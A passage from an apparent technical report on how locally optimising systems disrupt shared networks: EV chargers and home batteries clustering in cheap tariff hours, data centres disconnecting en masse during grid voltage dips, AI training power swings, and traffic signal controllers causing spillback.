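Some evidence also comes from physical transformers. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews 44 studies of price-responsive cars, six of them based on field data. In one, Brylle and colleagues examined Danish meter readings from industrial sites and, for one week, a residential substation. They found that 76% of the events in which load exceeded capacity occurred in the cheap night hours. In another, Brinkel and colleagues tested public chargers on five real networks in Utrecht. Price-optimised charging reduced the share of time that transformers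 were overloaded from 1.6% to 1.3%, but the network charge also rose with the transformer's load, and the operator capped charging when prices were lowest.

### Random start times

The simplest remedy is for each charger to wait a random time before it starts. In Great Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require new home and workplace chargers to apply a random delay of up to 10 minutes by default, and to support delays of up to 30 minutes. The rule is meant to prevent surges on the national grid, according to *New EV Smart Charging Regulations (01/07/2022)*, a help page from the charging company Electric Miles. Owners can override the delay, and it does not apply when the charger is providing a flexibility service.

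A short delay smooths the sudden jump in demand at 23:30, but it does little to reduce the peak load on a local transformer because each car charges for hours. The table shows the highest charging load for the forty cars above, each of which needs three hours of charging.

| Start rule | Highest charging load |
|---|---|
| All at 23:30 | 280 kW |
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | 280 kW |
| Random delay of up to 30 minutes | 280 kW |
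| Random start between 23:30 and 02:30 | 280 kW |
| Half at 23:30, half at 02:30 | 140 kW |

Even starting each car at a random time across the whole permitted range does not lower the peak. At 02:30 the last cars have just started and the first are about to finish, so all forty are charging. Random starts work better when charging takes less time. If each car needs only two hours, the starts can spread over four hours, and on average at most half the cars charge at once.

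A better rule for the three-hour cars is to have each charger start at either 23:30 or 02:30, chosen at random. About twenty cars then charge in each half of the night, and the chargers don't need to communicate. On any given night, the chance that more than thirty cars charge in the same half is less than one in a thousand.

Simulations in Hirth's review show that randomising start times lowers the peak but may not prevent an overload. Jones and colleagues simulated ten US networks and found that chargers with a fixed rule to start as soon as the cheap period began raised the residential peak by 20%, while random starts lowered it by 5%. Hein and colleagues simulated a rural German network in which 30% of homes had electric cars and heat pumps. Optimising schedulers loaded the transformer to 253% of its rating, and random starts loaded it to 112%, which is still an overload.

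Suppliers can also give different customers different cheap hours. Wu and colleagues simulated an Australian network in which every household with a car used a timer set for the same tariff. A single shared start time overloaded 34 of 56 transformers, compared with 5 under a flat price. Staggered start times avoided the overloads.

### Paying aggregators to spread demand

Samende and colleagues propose a payment that accounts for the local network. The network operator gives each aggregator a capacity band, based on its past demand and current conditions, and updates it periodically. The aggregator's demand should ideally stay between 40% and 70% of the allocated capacity. Demand above 100% is in the "critical overload" zone.

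The payment has three parts. The aggregator earns a fixed fee for every kilowatt-hour below its allocated capacity. If it exceeds that allocation, the operator may withhold part of the payment, but can waive this when the network has spare capacity. The aggregator also earns a reward that increases the more evenly it spreads its demand compared with before.

Suppose the operator allocates 200 kW to the aggregator in our example. Forty chargers starting together use 140% of the allocation and put the payment at risk. Two groups of twenty, charging one after the other, use 70% at a time, which is the top of the ideal range. The aggregator now has a reason to stagger the charging, even though the households' bills are the same either way.

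The 2025 paper describes how such a service would work but leaves its real-time use to later research. Energy Systems Catapult has since reported the results of the wider project, in which 165 homes with electric cars, heat pumps or storage heaters took part in five live trials between December 2024 and June 2025. Live data from the homes fed a simulated local network, whose condition determined the next signals to the devices. The trials tested two services. SSEN, the network operator behind the project, designed the first to reward companies for keeping their customers' peak demand within a pre-agreed share of capacity. Under the second, the companies received requests to raise or lower demand as conditions changed.

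National night tariffs largely outweighed both. Moving a car's charging out of the cheap hours would be worthwhile only if a local payment covered the price difference of about 24 pence per kilowatt-hour. In the last trial, some car owners let their schedulers work as if the price were flat, and peak charging fell by up to about half. That reduction includes the effect of removing the tariff, so it does not measure the effect of the payment alone.

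The first service gave predictable results. The second was hard to run at short notice, and Energy Systems Catapult recommends setting schedules a day ahead instead. Staggering charging within the cheap hours costs households nothing, so a small payment may still be enough where those hours leave time for every car to charge.

### Home batteries and energy managers

A home battery can relieve the local network by storing power when demand is low and supplying the house in the evening. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) simulates 100 German homes, with software running each battery to minimise the household's bill, given perfect knowledge of future prices. A few batteries lower the local peak. But if prices stay fixed, batteries in more than 15 to 20% of homes create a new peak on winter nights. With batteries in half the homes, the peak is 83% higher than without any.

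A field experiment in Hirth's review showed the same effect. Lopez Garcia and colleagues studied 708 battery installations at low-income households in Great Britain, on a tariff that was cheapest from 02:00 to 05:00. Average household imports peaked at 02:00, about 40% higher than the evening peak had been before the batteries were installed.

Energy managers coordinate a battery with the home's other devices. PassivSystems' *MADE* (2020) reports a British trial in five homes, each with a battery, solar panels, a heat pump and a car charger. The controller learned a model of how each house held heat and used it to optimise the schedule every 15 minutes. More coordination within the home lowered bills, but even slight changes in the tariff could create peaks as the batteries charged on cheap power. The controller could reduce these peaks at a small cost to the household, provided the household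 kept most of its access to cheap electricity. Five homes are too few to show how a whole neighbourhood would behave.

Learned controllers are not necessarily better for the network. Mueller, de Jongh and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of machine learning and MPC methods*, simulated 13 German homes with batteries and solar panels. Learned controllers needed less computing time than controllers that optimised with a model, but they scored worse on the objective and broke network limits more often. The study was done from the network operator's perspective, so it does not test learned controllers designed only to cut a household's bill.

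### When the price responds to charging

Most simulations keep electricity prices fixed no matter how many devices respond to them. Hirth argues that this exaggerates the peak, since millions of cars charging in the cheapest hour make that hour more expensive. In a simulation where half of 100 homes have a price-optimised car, the local peak rises by 260% with fixed prices but only by 5% when prices respond. Both figures allow for the extra electricity the cars use. With home batteries instead of cars, the peak is 6% lower than without batteries.

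In Hirth's analytical model, national demand minus wind and solar power falls to a low point at night and rises again, changing by *r* gigawatts per hour on each side. Storage fills this dip from the bottom until the price is the same throughout. If the filled part has depth *D*, it is a triangle 2*D*/*r* hours wide with an area of *D*²/*r*. That area equals *E*, the total energy going into storage, so *D* = √(*rE*). A neighbourhood with a share *s* of the storage therefore charges at *s*√(*rE*) at most.

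For example, fifty batteries of 8 kilowatt-hours hold 400 of the 136 million kilowatt-hours in Hirth's national case. If demand changes by 5 gigawatts per hour on either side of the dip, the charging that fills it peaks at about 26 gigawatts nationally, and the neighbourhood's share of that peak is about 77 kilowatts. With fixed prices, all fifty batteries would charge at their full 4 kilowatts, or 200 kilowatts together.

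This correction does not help with a fixed night tariff, because the price stays the same however many cars are charging. It also works poorly where cars are concentrated in a few areas, since a national price barely responds to demand in one neighbourhood. When Hirth placed the cars in only a quarter of the local networks, the peak in those networks rose by 78% even with responsive prices.

The result also assumes that suppliers correctly predict how their customers' devices will respond, and Hirth says anecdotal evidence suggests they do not. If one hour is slightly cheaper in the published prices, all the batteries may shift their charging to it. Once suppliers expect this, that hour becomes the most expensive and the batteries shift away again. According to the slides *The future of Load Managed Areas (LMAs)*, a workshop in the first phase of the British project raised a similar concern.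 The slides list both herding and "hunting", or repeated overcorrection, as possible problems.

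## How do data centres that protect themselves disturb the power grid?

A data centre's computers have to run without interruption, so it keeps batteries and generators in case grid power fails. Protection devices monitor the incoming voltage and switch the computers to the backup supply when it moves too far from normal. Most of these devices follow fixed rules chosen by manufacturers and site engineers, and do not learn or optimise. The best evidence about them comes from real events on the grid. Each rule makes sense for its own site, but when many nearby sites apply similar rules to the same disturbance, the grid loses a large amount of demand at once. This is herding, as with the car chargers, except that the shared signal is the voltage instead of a price.

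Generators have to match demand from moment to moment. When demand suddenly drops, they briefly produce too much power and spin faster, which raises the grid's frequency. Voltage also rises, because less of it is lost along lines that carry less power. Regulators therefore want data centres to be able to stay connected during a brief disturbance, which is called ride-through.

### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

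On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (January 2025) reconstructs what followed. Its publisher, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid.

The line's protection worked correctly and cut off the fault within 42 milliseconds. Many faults on overhead lines are temporary, so utilities set their equipment to reconnect a line automatically in case the fault has gone, which is called reclosing. In this case the fault was still there, and each of the three attempts pulled the voltage down again. In the last two attempts, the ends of the line reconnected separately, causing two dips each time. Including the original fault, there were six dips in all.

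| Dip | Time after first dip | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 42 ms | Arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 66 ms | First attempt, both ends |
| 3 | 15.9 s | 58 ms | Second attempt, one end |
| 4 | 21.3 s | 50 ms | Second attempt, other end |
| 5 | 76.2 s | 66 ms | Third attempt, one end |
| 6 | 81.7 s | 59 ms | Third attempt, other end |

During the dips, the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. The dips lasted about a third of a second in total.

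A data centre's backup supply determines how long it stays off the grid after a voltage dip. At many sites, a battery takes over instantly, and the computers return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. Other sites use a heavy flywheel, which supplies power until a diesel engine has started. Staff usually have to reconnect these sites by hand, so they stay off the grid much longer.

Some sites also count the dips. A typical rule moves the whole site to backup power after three dips within one minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it manually. On 10 July the third dip came 15.9 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it because data centres' own equipment disconnected them.

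The grid's frequency rose from 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks, which raise the voltage when lines are heavily loaded. NERC concluded that neither change threatened reliability that day, but planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations and not of this much demand.

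A small change to either the sites' disconnection rules or the utility's reclosing rules would have prevented most of the loss. No one-minute period contained more than four dips, so sites set to disconnect at the fifth dip in a minute would have stayed connected. The utility could instead have left more than a minute between reclosing attempts, so that no minute contained more than two dips, but this would keep some lines out of service for longer after a temporary fault. NERC recommends that utilities consider voltage-sensitive customers when they configure reclosing.

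### One fault, two waves

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. At 7:56 in the morning, a mechanical failure disconnected a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, the protection again cleared the fault properly. This time, a single fault was enough to make data centres with a combined demand of 2,970 megawatts start switching to backup power, and the voltage on the grid rose. The high voltage then caused a second group of data centres, with a demand of 1,099 megawatts, to leave the grid.

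PJM's control centre reduced generation and used other equipment to lower the voltage. It brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, while the standards allow 30, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

Early totals for the event differ. The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, but in August PJM gave a total of about 3,800. Its measured demand fell by 3,779 megawatts, from 99,984 to 96,205. Some sites in the first wave may have returned to the grid before the second wave left it, which would make the net loss smaller than the sum. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) gives roughly 3,000 megawatts, close to the first wave alone. PJM (2026) puts the total at nearly 3,900 megawatts in its November proposal for new rules.

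The second wave differs from ordinary herding because its sites reacted to a rise in voltage that other data centres had caused by disconnecting. The first wave had reacted to a line fault that none of its sites had caused. The second group had stayed connected through that fault and might well have remained so if the first group had not left. Its sites had to start their generators and risk a generator failing, and the first group's objective does not include these burdens.

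Suppose the voltage rises by 2% of its normal level for every 1,000 megawatts of data-centre load that disconnect. A first wave of 3,000 megawatts raises it to 106%. A second group of 1,000 megawatts is set to disconnect at 105%, so it drops off too and the voltage reaches 108%. If a third group of the same size is set to disconnect at 107%, it follows and the voltage reaches 110%. If its setting is 112%, it stays connected and the chain stops. The total load lost therefore depends on the settings at all the sites, and no site can work it out from its own settings alone. Each site's protection is like a shield that checks only one building, and a later section discusses how much of the network such a shield should cover.

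A third event of this type occurred on 17 February 2025, when about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the same part of the grid. According to POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, NERC counted two losses above 1,000 megawatts in 2025 and many more above 100. NERC's and PJM's accounts do not separate AI computing from other data centre work, so the events show how large computing sites affect a grid but not how much of the problem is due to AI.

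### Why data centres leave early

Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, explains in a personal commentary for POWER Magazine why the settings are so cautious. Switching to a battery for a moment has almost no downside for a site, while a voltage dip that reaches the computers can stop them and interrupt customers' work. When data centres were few and small, their disconnections had little effect on the grid, so engineers had no reason to consider effects outside the building.

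The industry then grew quickly and copied the same designs from one campus to the next. As a result, many sites now respond to the same dip in the same way. Protection engineers normally keep devices from acting all at once by grading them, so that the one closest to a fault acts first and the others wait. The thousands of devices in separate data centres are not graded against one another.

Counting rules are harder to defend, since they can keep a site on generators for hours after the voltage has recovered. They presumably exist because repeated dips may signal that the supply is about to fail, and because batteries need time to recharge. But counting dips does not distinguish a failing grid from a utility's routine attempts to reconnect a line. Savalia recommends abandoning rules that keep a site off the grid for hours. Utilities should also publish their reclosing sequences so that data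 centres can account for them.

Staying connected also has drawbacks for data centres. Engineers have to let a disturbance travel further into the building than current designs allow. Sites have to install fault recorders, share their protection settings with grid planners, and undergo tests that raise and lower the voltage by 10% while the computers are running. Some equipment needs only new settings. Other equipment needs new software from its manufacturer or a redesign that takes years, and some existing sites cannot ride through a voltage dip at all.

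Savalia still thinks staying connected is in the industry's interest. Grid companies increasingly offer faster connections to customers who agree to reduce their demand on request. A data centre can hardly offer that flexibility if it also disconnects without warning.

Accurate data about how their equipment responds to voltage dips may also make some sites look less risky in planners' studies. When planners do not know a data centre's settings, a Texas guidance paper tells them to assume that it disconnects from the grid if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it does not reconnect. The July 2024 dips were all deeper and longer than that, so a simulation with this assumption would disconnect all the affected sites at the first dip, but most of the lasting loss actually came at the third.

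### Why AI training makes demand swing

Data centres can also disturb the grid while they stay connected. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, which process separate batches of data at the same time. After each step they exchange results, and chips that finish early use much less power while they wait for the rest. The training software follows a fixed sequence regardless of conditions on the grid.

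Suppose a training run uses 50,000 chips that each draw 1,000 watts when computing and 400 when waiting. Together, the chips draw 50 megawatts when computing and 20 when waiting. If each step has 1.5 seconds of computing and half a second of waiting, demand drops by 30 megawatts and recovers every two seconds. Longer pauses occur when the chips save a copy of the model or when a fault stops the whole run.

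A swing of 30 megawatts is small compared with the losses in Virginia, but repeated swings can have a larger effect. Power grids have natural oscillations, in which generators in one region speed up slightly while those in another slow down. Each cycle typically takes between one and ten seconds. If demand rises and falls at the same rhythm, each swing in demand adds to the oscillation.

For a single natural oscillation, a standard formula gives the size of the response compared with that to an equally large but very slow change:

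*A* = 1 ÷ √((1 − *r*²)² + (2*dr*)²)

*r* is the frequency of the demand divided by the grid's natural frequency, and *d* is the damping ratio, which measures how quickly the oscillation dies out by itself. The table uses *d* = 0.05.

| Demand frequency ÷ natural frequency | Amplification |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.8 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.3 |

If a data centre's load swings at exactly the grid's natural frequency, a swing of 30 megawatts has the same effect as a slow change of 300 megawatts. A 10% difference in frequency cuts the effect by more than half. The oscillation also takes time to build up, reaching about 96% of its full size after ten cycles with this damping. It therefore takes repeated swings to produce the effect, such as those from a training run that repeats the same step for weeks, rather than a single pause. With a damping ratio of 0.03, the maximum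 amplification rises from 10 to almost 17.

Real grids have many natural oscillations, and how strongly a data centre excites each one depends on where it is connected. If its demand rises and falls abruptly in a repeating cycle, it also produces oscillations faster than that cycle. A load that repeatedly switches on for three seconds and off for three, for instance, includes a two-second oscillation a third as strong as the main six-second one. Engineers therefore cannot rule out a problem just because the length of a training step differs from the periods of the grid's natural oscillations.

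The oscillation on Kaua'i arose because inverters reacted to one another, whereas a training run's power demand rises and falls at the same rate whatever the grid does. Changing a feedback setting would therefore not stop these swings, although better damping elsewhere would make the grid respond less to them.

Meta described such swings in power demand in its 2024 report on the Llama 3 language models. Tens of thousands of chips changed their power use together while they waited for data or saved a copy of the model, which moved the data centre's demand by tens of megawatts. The 2025 paper *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, presents measurements from working training systems and warns that swings at certain frequencies could physically damage the grid.

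The evidence of harm to the grid is less specific. The American Public Power Association (2026) says that in May 2026 NERC reported observing large losses of demand and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds" at computing sites. Operators have little or no time to respond to changes that fast. But NERC's category of computing sites includes cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres as well as AI training, and the association's summary does not link the oscillations to training runs or to a natural frequency of the grid.

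### Smoothing the swings

Choukse and colleagues tested remedies on real hardware and in a simulator. They considered changes to the software, the chips and the building's power supply, and recommended a combination.

The software can give waiting chips meaningless calculations so that they keep using power. This needs no new equipment but wastes energy. In the example above, average demand is 42.5 megawatts without this filler work and 50 with it, an increase of about 18%. The operator can save some of that energy by letting power fall partway, but then part of the swing still reaches the grid.

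Chips can also limit how quickly their own power use rises and falls. Slower changes are less likely to excite an oscillation. However, raising power slowly may delay training, and lowering it slowly wastes energy.

Batteries or capacitors near the computers can absorb power during the pauses and return it when the chips start work again. To keep demand at a constant 42.5 megawatts in the example, they would have to take in 22.5 megawatts for half a second. That is only about 3 kilowatt-hours, less than many home batteries hold, but the equipment must handle 22.5 megawatts and repeat the cycle every two seconds. Absorbing the full 30-megawatt drop during a one-minute pause would take 500 kilowatt-hours of storage.

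Staggering the work, which helped with car chargers, is less useful here. Chips in one training run cannot simply take turns because each needs the others' results. The power swings of separate runs can partly cancel out if their steps do not line up. Four equal runs with independent timing typically produce a combined swing about twice that of one run, instead of four times. This cancelling does not help a site that devotes most of its chips to a single model.

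All these remedies cost the data centre money or computing time, while much of the benefit goes to generators and other customers.

### The earlier problem with solar inverters

Grid operators have dealt with synchronised disconnection before. Inverters connect solar panels to the grid, and older German rules required many of them to disconnect as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 hertz, slightly above the European standard of 50. A high frequency means too much generation, so the rule was reasonable while solar power was rare. As solar power spread, a growing share of the country's generation was set to disconnect at the same frequency.

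Suppose a grid has 2 gigawatts too much generation, and 10 gigawatts of solar power disconnect together at 50.2 hertz. The surplus becomes a shortage of 8 gigawatts. Grid operators in continental Europe hold about 3 gigawatts in reserve for sudden imbalances, so a shortage of this size could cause power cuts. The solar inverters reduce an existing surplus but cut far too much generation, whereas data centres that disconnect create a surplus where there was none.

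Germany changed the rule for new inverters so that their output falls gradually, by 40% for each hertz above 50.2. At 50.3 hertz, 10 gigawatts of solar output therefore falls by only 0.4 gigawatts. From 2012 the government also had many older systems refitted, which took years. It is easier to settle such rules before the equipment spreads.

Data centres could copy part of this solution by varying how many voltage dips they tolerate before disconnecting. If, in July 2024, a third of the 1,260 megawatts had disconnected after three dips in a minute, a third after four and a third after five, the grid would have lost 420 megawatts at the third dip and 420 at the fourth, and the rest would have stayed connected. Varying the voltage thresholds would have made little difference, because the voltage fell so far that it would have crossed almost any of them.

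The United States had a similar problem with wind and solar plants whose inverters disconnected during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for these plants in 2019. As POWER Magazine notes, mandatory standards eventually followed, and Savalia expects the same for data centres.

### Rules for staying connected

Of the ride-through rules for data centres described below, only Texas's was in force by early December 2026. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve NERC's standards and PJM's proposed rules before they take effect.

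| Measure | Date | Ride-through | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC alert | 4 May 2026 | No binding requirement for data centres | Deadline for replies passed on 3 August |
| Texas rule | 9 July 2026 | Yes | In force since 1 August |
| FERC order to NERC | 16 July 2026 | Orders NERC to write standards | First standards due by 31 December |
| NERC's first standards | November 2026 | Planned for a second phase | Proposal submitted to FERC |
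| PJM's proposed rules | 16 November 2026 | Yes | Proposed start on 16 January 2027 |

The May alert set out seven actions on matters such as modelling, fault recording and protection settings. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that the alert went to companies on NERC's register, which did not include data centres. NERC (2026) addressed the actions even to grid companies that had no large computing sites yet but might be asked to connect one. Replies to an earlier alert had shown that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such sites.

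Webb (2026) reports in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* that the Texas regulator unanimously adopted its rule to prevent cascading power cuts. The rule covers voltage and frequency, and limits how quickly a site may return to normal consumption, since a sudden return could cause a new imbalance. According to Henry, a draft NERC paper suggests using the rule as the baseline for future standards elsewhere, with local changes where studies support them.

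FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued in July six days before the large loss in Virginia, made NERC's voluntary timetable binding. NERC must also submit a plan for the second phase by 1 March 2027.

NERC's August drafts (NERC, 2026) covered studies before connection, data for grid operators, and the coordination of protection systems. Coordination could address mismatches like the one between reclosing and counting rules. But a manager at PJM said in August that the first phase would not set minimum ride-through requirements, which NERC expected to add in 2027. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November.

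PJM acted sooner on ride-through, partly because of pressure from FERC. In June, FERC objected that PJM's terms of service set no ride-through requirements for large customers. In September, PJM (2026) presented a first proposal, and one of its directors called the repeated disconnections "unsustainable". The November version would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more. New sites would have to comply before they connect. Existing sites would have until January 2028, a year after the requirements start. Sites that open later but are not treated as new would have a year from the start of commercial operation.

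PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them. This is plausible because preventing the first wave would also remove the cause of the second. But all six dips in 2024 were shorter than 70 milliseconds, and most of the demand that was eventually lost had stayed connected through the first two. A rule that covers only the depth and length of a single dip would not prevent disconnections triggered by the number of dips, so it also has to state how many dips in a row a site must withstand.

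Size limits leave another gap, because small sites can also share the same protection settings and disconnect together. In August, POWER Magazine described draft NERC criteria that began at 20 megawatts. By October, the threshold was 50 megawatts for sites connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. The higher threshold spares smaller operators the cost of compliance, but thirty 40-megawatt sites, all below it, could remove 1,200 megawatts from the grid at once. That is about as much as disconnected at the third dip in 2024.

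## When does a traffic signal that clears its own queue block the next junction?

A traffic signal disrupts neighbouring junctions when it sends cars onto a road faster than the next junction can let them off. Once that road is full, the junction feeding it cannot send any more cars that way. Most of the evidence on this comes from proofs and simulations, with only a few field trials.

### How a full road stops the junction behind it

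Cars leave a green light in a group, about one every two seconds in each lane. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of 1,764 cars an hour for traffic going straight on, so a 30-second green releases about 15 cars. They reach the next junction more or less together, where they pass without stopping if the light is green and all join the queue if it is red.

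A road also has room for only so many cars. If each stopped car takes up 7.5 metres, a single 150-metre lane holds 20. Two 30-second greens are enough to fill it if no cars leave at the other end. The queue then blocks the junction behind it, which engineers call spillback. Drivers heading elsewhere can get stuck as well. In a simulation by Al Asif and colleagues, one car waiting to enter a full lane held up every car behind it, even though the road's other lanes had space.

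Suppose a signal has 20 cars waiting to go north and 12 waiting to go east. The road to the north has room for only two more cars and a red light at its far end, while the road to the east is empty. A controller that always serves the longest queue gives north the green, and two cars move. The northern road is now full, but 18 cars are still waiting to enter it, so the controller gives north the green again and no cars move. A green of about 25 seconds would have cleared the 12 eastbound cars, but they are still waiting in front of an empty road, and their queue may grow until it blocks the junction behind them.

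### Max-pressure control

Max-pressure control avoids this mistake by subtracting the queue that cars would join from the queue they would leave. In the example, north scores 20 − 18 = 2 and east scores 12 − 0 = 12, so the controller picks east. Max-pressure control follows a fixed rule and does not learn. Each junction needs only the queue lengths on the roads leading to and from it.

The full formula gives each movement from a road *l* to a road *m* a weight:

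*w*(*l*,*m*) = *x*(*l*,*m*) − Σ *r*(*m*,*p*) × *x*(*m*,*p*)

Here *x*(*l*,*m*) is the number of cars on *l* waiting to enter *m*, and *r*(*m*,*p*) is the share of cars on *m* that continue to a further road *p*. The sum covers every such *p*. The controller multiplies each weight by the rate at which cars can make that movement on green. It then adds up the results for each set of movements that can safely have green together, and gives green to the set with the highest total.

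The sum is a weighted average of the queues on the road ahead, so it is lower when the cars there are going in different directions. If all 18 cars on the northern road are going straight on, the average is 18. If half of them are turning right, there are two queues of 9 and the average is 9. North then scores 11 instead of 2, although the road still has only two free places.

Tassiulas and Ephremides introduced the max-pressure rule in 1992 for radio networks, and two research groups separately adapted it to traffic signals in 2012 and 2013. Its main attraction is that it provably keeps the average number of waiting cars from growing without limit whenever any signal policy can, without needing to know the demand in advance. *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (2012) shows that when demand is too high for max-pressure to do this, even a policy with perfect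 knowledge of future arrivals would fail.

The proof uses the sum of the squares of all the queue lengths. Moving one car from a queue of *a* cars to a queue of *b* cars changes this sum by −2(*a* − *b*) + 2. In the example, moving one car north changes it by −2, and moving one car east changes it by −22. Max-pressure therefore roughly picks whatever reduces the sum fastest. When the queues are long and the network can serve the demand, the sum falls on average at every step, so the queues cannot keep growing.

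The theorem applies to a simplified model of traffic in which roads have unlimited space and a released car joins the next queue at once. Every turning movement has its own queue, and the share of drivers who turn each way stays constant. Even where these assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the average queue stays finite, so some drivers may still wait a long time.

### What limited road space changes

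*Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control* (Gregoire, Qian and colleagues, 2013) proves that when road space is limited, max-pressure can give green to cars that cannot move. Suppose 40 cars are waiting to go north and the northern road is full with 20. North scores 20 and east still scores 12, so north gets the green and no cars get through. This repeats at every decision until the northern road starts to clear. Meanwhile both queues keep growing, because the northbound cars face a full road and the eastbound cars face a red light. In the worst case, several junctions block one another and the queues never clear.

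To fix this, Gregoire and colleagues measure how full a road is instead of counting its cars. An empty road has a pressure of 0 and a full one a pressure of 1, whatever its length. No queue can then have a higher pressure than a full road ahead of it, so the controller gives no priority to sending cars there. Dividing the number of cars by the road's capacity would favour short roads, since one extra car adds 5% to a road for 20 cars but 1% to a road for 100. Their formula therefore gives every car equal weight in light traffic and raises the pressure more steeply as a road fills. They prove that a junction using this method is never idle while some car could move.

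However, this method has no stability proof for roads with limited space. Al Asif and colleagues describe another version, by Li and Jabari, that gives more weight to cars close to the junction and has a stability proof that allows for limited space on roads inside the network. But the proof still assumes unlimited space on the roads leading into the network. The model therefore keeps excess cars at the edge, where in a real city they would fill the surrounding streets.

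Al Asif and colleagues compared six versions of max-pressure on a simulated grid of 64 junctions. Li and Jabari's version had the lowest delays in most cases but needed the most data. Delays were almost the same whether the signals used the number of cars on a road or how full it was. The comparison gives little evidence about spillback, because all six versions had an added rule against sending cars into a full road and the junctions ran at only 56% of their capacity.

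Installing max-pressure at more junctions does not always help. In a simulation of a 33-junction network, also described in the review, Ahmed and colleagues used max-pressure everywhere and reduced total travel time by 8.2% compared with fixed signal timings. Using it at only eight selected junctions reduced travel time by 10.4%, and the best result was 11.4%, with 20 junctions. So at some of the remaining junctions, reacting to local delay slowed the network as a whole. The researchers chose the junctions by testing many combinations in the same simulation, so the advantage over using max-pressure everywhere may be smaller in different traffic.

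### Learned signals and their rewards

A signal trained by reinforcement learning is often rewarded for keeping its own queues short. Such a controller may avoid giving the longest queue a green towards a full road, because it would learn that this does not shorten the queue. But it can still fill a road that has space left. Suppose at least ten cars are waiting to go north onto a road with ten free places, and eight are waiting to go east onto an empty road. A green for north removes ten cars from the junction's queues and a green for east removes eight, so north earns the higher reward, even though it fills the northern road.

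*CoordLight* uses a reward that also counts the queues on the roads leading away from the junction, which are the neighbours' incoming queues. In the example, the ten northbound cars only move from one counted queue to another, so the total stays the same. The eight eastbound cars keep moving along the empty road and drop out of the total, so the reward is higher for letting them through. The table shows average travel times, in seconds, from simulations of three cities, using the heaviest traffic for each.

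| Controller | Jinan, 12 junctions | Hangzhou, 16 junctions | New York, 196 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 346 | 359 | 1,660 |
| Max-pressure | 274 | 349 | 1,536 |
| MPLight (learned) | 301 | 282 | 1,597 |
| SocialLight (learned) | 218 | 289 | 1,107 |
| CoordLight (learned) | 199 | 251 | 1,039 |

CoordLight's travel time in New York was 32% lower than with max-pressure. We can't attribute this to the reward alone, because CoordLight also has more detailed traffic data and a learning method that accounts for the actions of neighbouring signals. MPLight's reward is based on pressure, so it also reflects the roads ahead, yet traffic moved more slowly under MPLight than under the simple max-pressure rule in five of the seven scenarios. The researchers trained a separate controller for each scenario, so the results do not show how well these controllers handle unfamiliar traffic.

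An earlier study, *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Koohy, Stein and colleagues, 2022), gives more reason for caution about neighbour data. It tested 11 rewards in a simulation of the German city of Ingolstadt, where each junction had its own learned controller. For comparison, it included MOVA, a commercial system common in Britain that adapts to traffic but does not learn. The table gives the average waiting time per car in seconds for some of the rewards.

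| Reward based on | Normal traffic | 50% more traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length × longest wait | 41 | 118 |
| Longest wait | 45 | 182 |
| Longest wait, including neighbours | 50 | 337 |
| Queue length | 67 | 320 |
| Pressure | 275 | 652 |
| Average speed | 1,282 | 1,380 |
| MOVA, for comparison | 163 | 220 |

An earlier study of a single junction found that rewarding average speed worked best. In normal traffic in the network, the same reward made cars wait nearly eight times as long as MOVA did. Koohy and colleagues suggest that a controller may be unable to tell whether a low reward was caused by its own choices or by a signal upstream.

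When a junction's reward included its neighbours' longest wait as well as its own, waiting time showed no clear change in normal traffic and almost doubled in heavy traffic. One possible reason is that much of a neighbour's waiting time depends on decisions the junction does not make, so the effect of the junction's own decisions is harder to learn. The results also varied widely across the 20 runs of each reward.

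In *Toward Dependency Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that junctions can learn separately and still reach the best result for the road network if there is no spillback, but that with spillback a single learner has to consider all the junctions together. When the roads have space, their method updates only the parts of the neural network that belong to each junction. When a road is full, it also updates the parts that link the junctions.

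In simulations of two junctions, this sped up learning and gave better results than the alternatives as congestion grew. But the argument accounts only for spillback. On real roads, junctions also depend on each other through the timing of groups of cars, so separate learning may not be ideal even when there is no spillback.

Sen and Bhatnagar (2025) prove in *Convergence of Multiagent Learning Systems for Traffic control* that, under certain conditions, the estimates of separate learners settle down instead of changing forever as the junctions react to one another. Each learner tries to reduce the average queueing at its own junction and its neighbours, with the queueing in each lane rated as low, medium or high. The estimates could still settle on signal timings that are not the best for the network.

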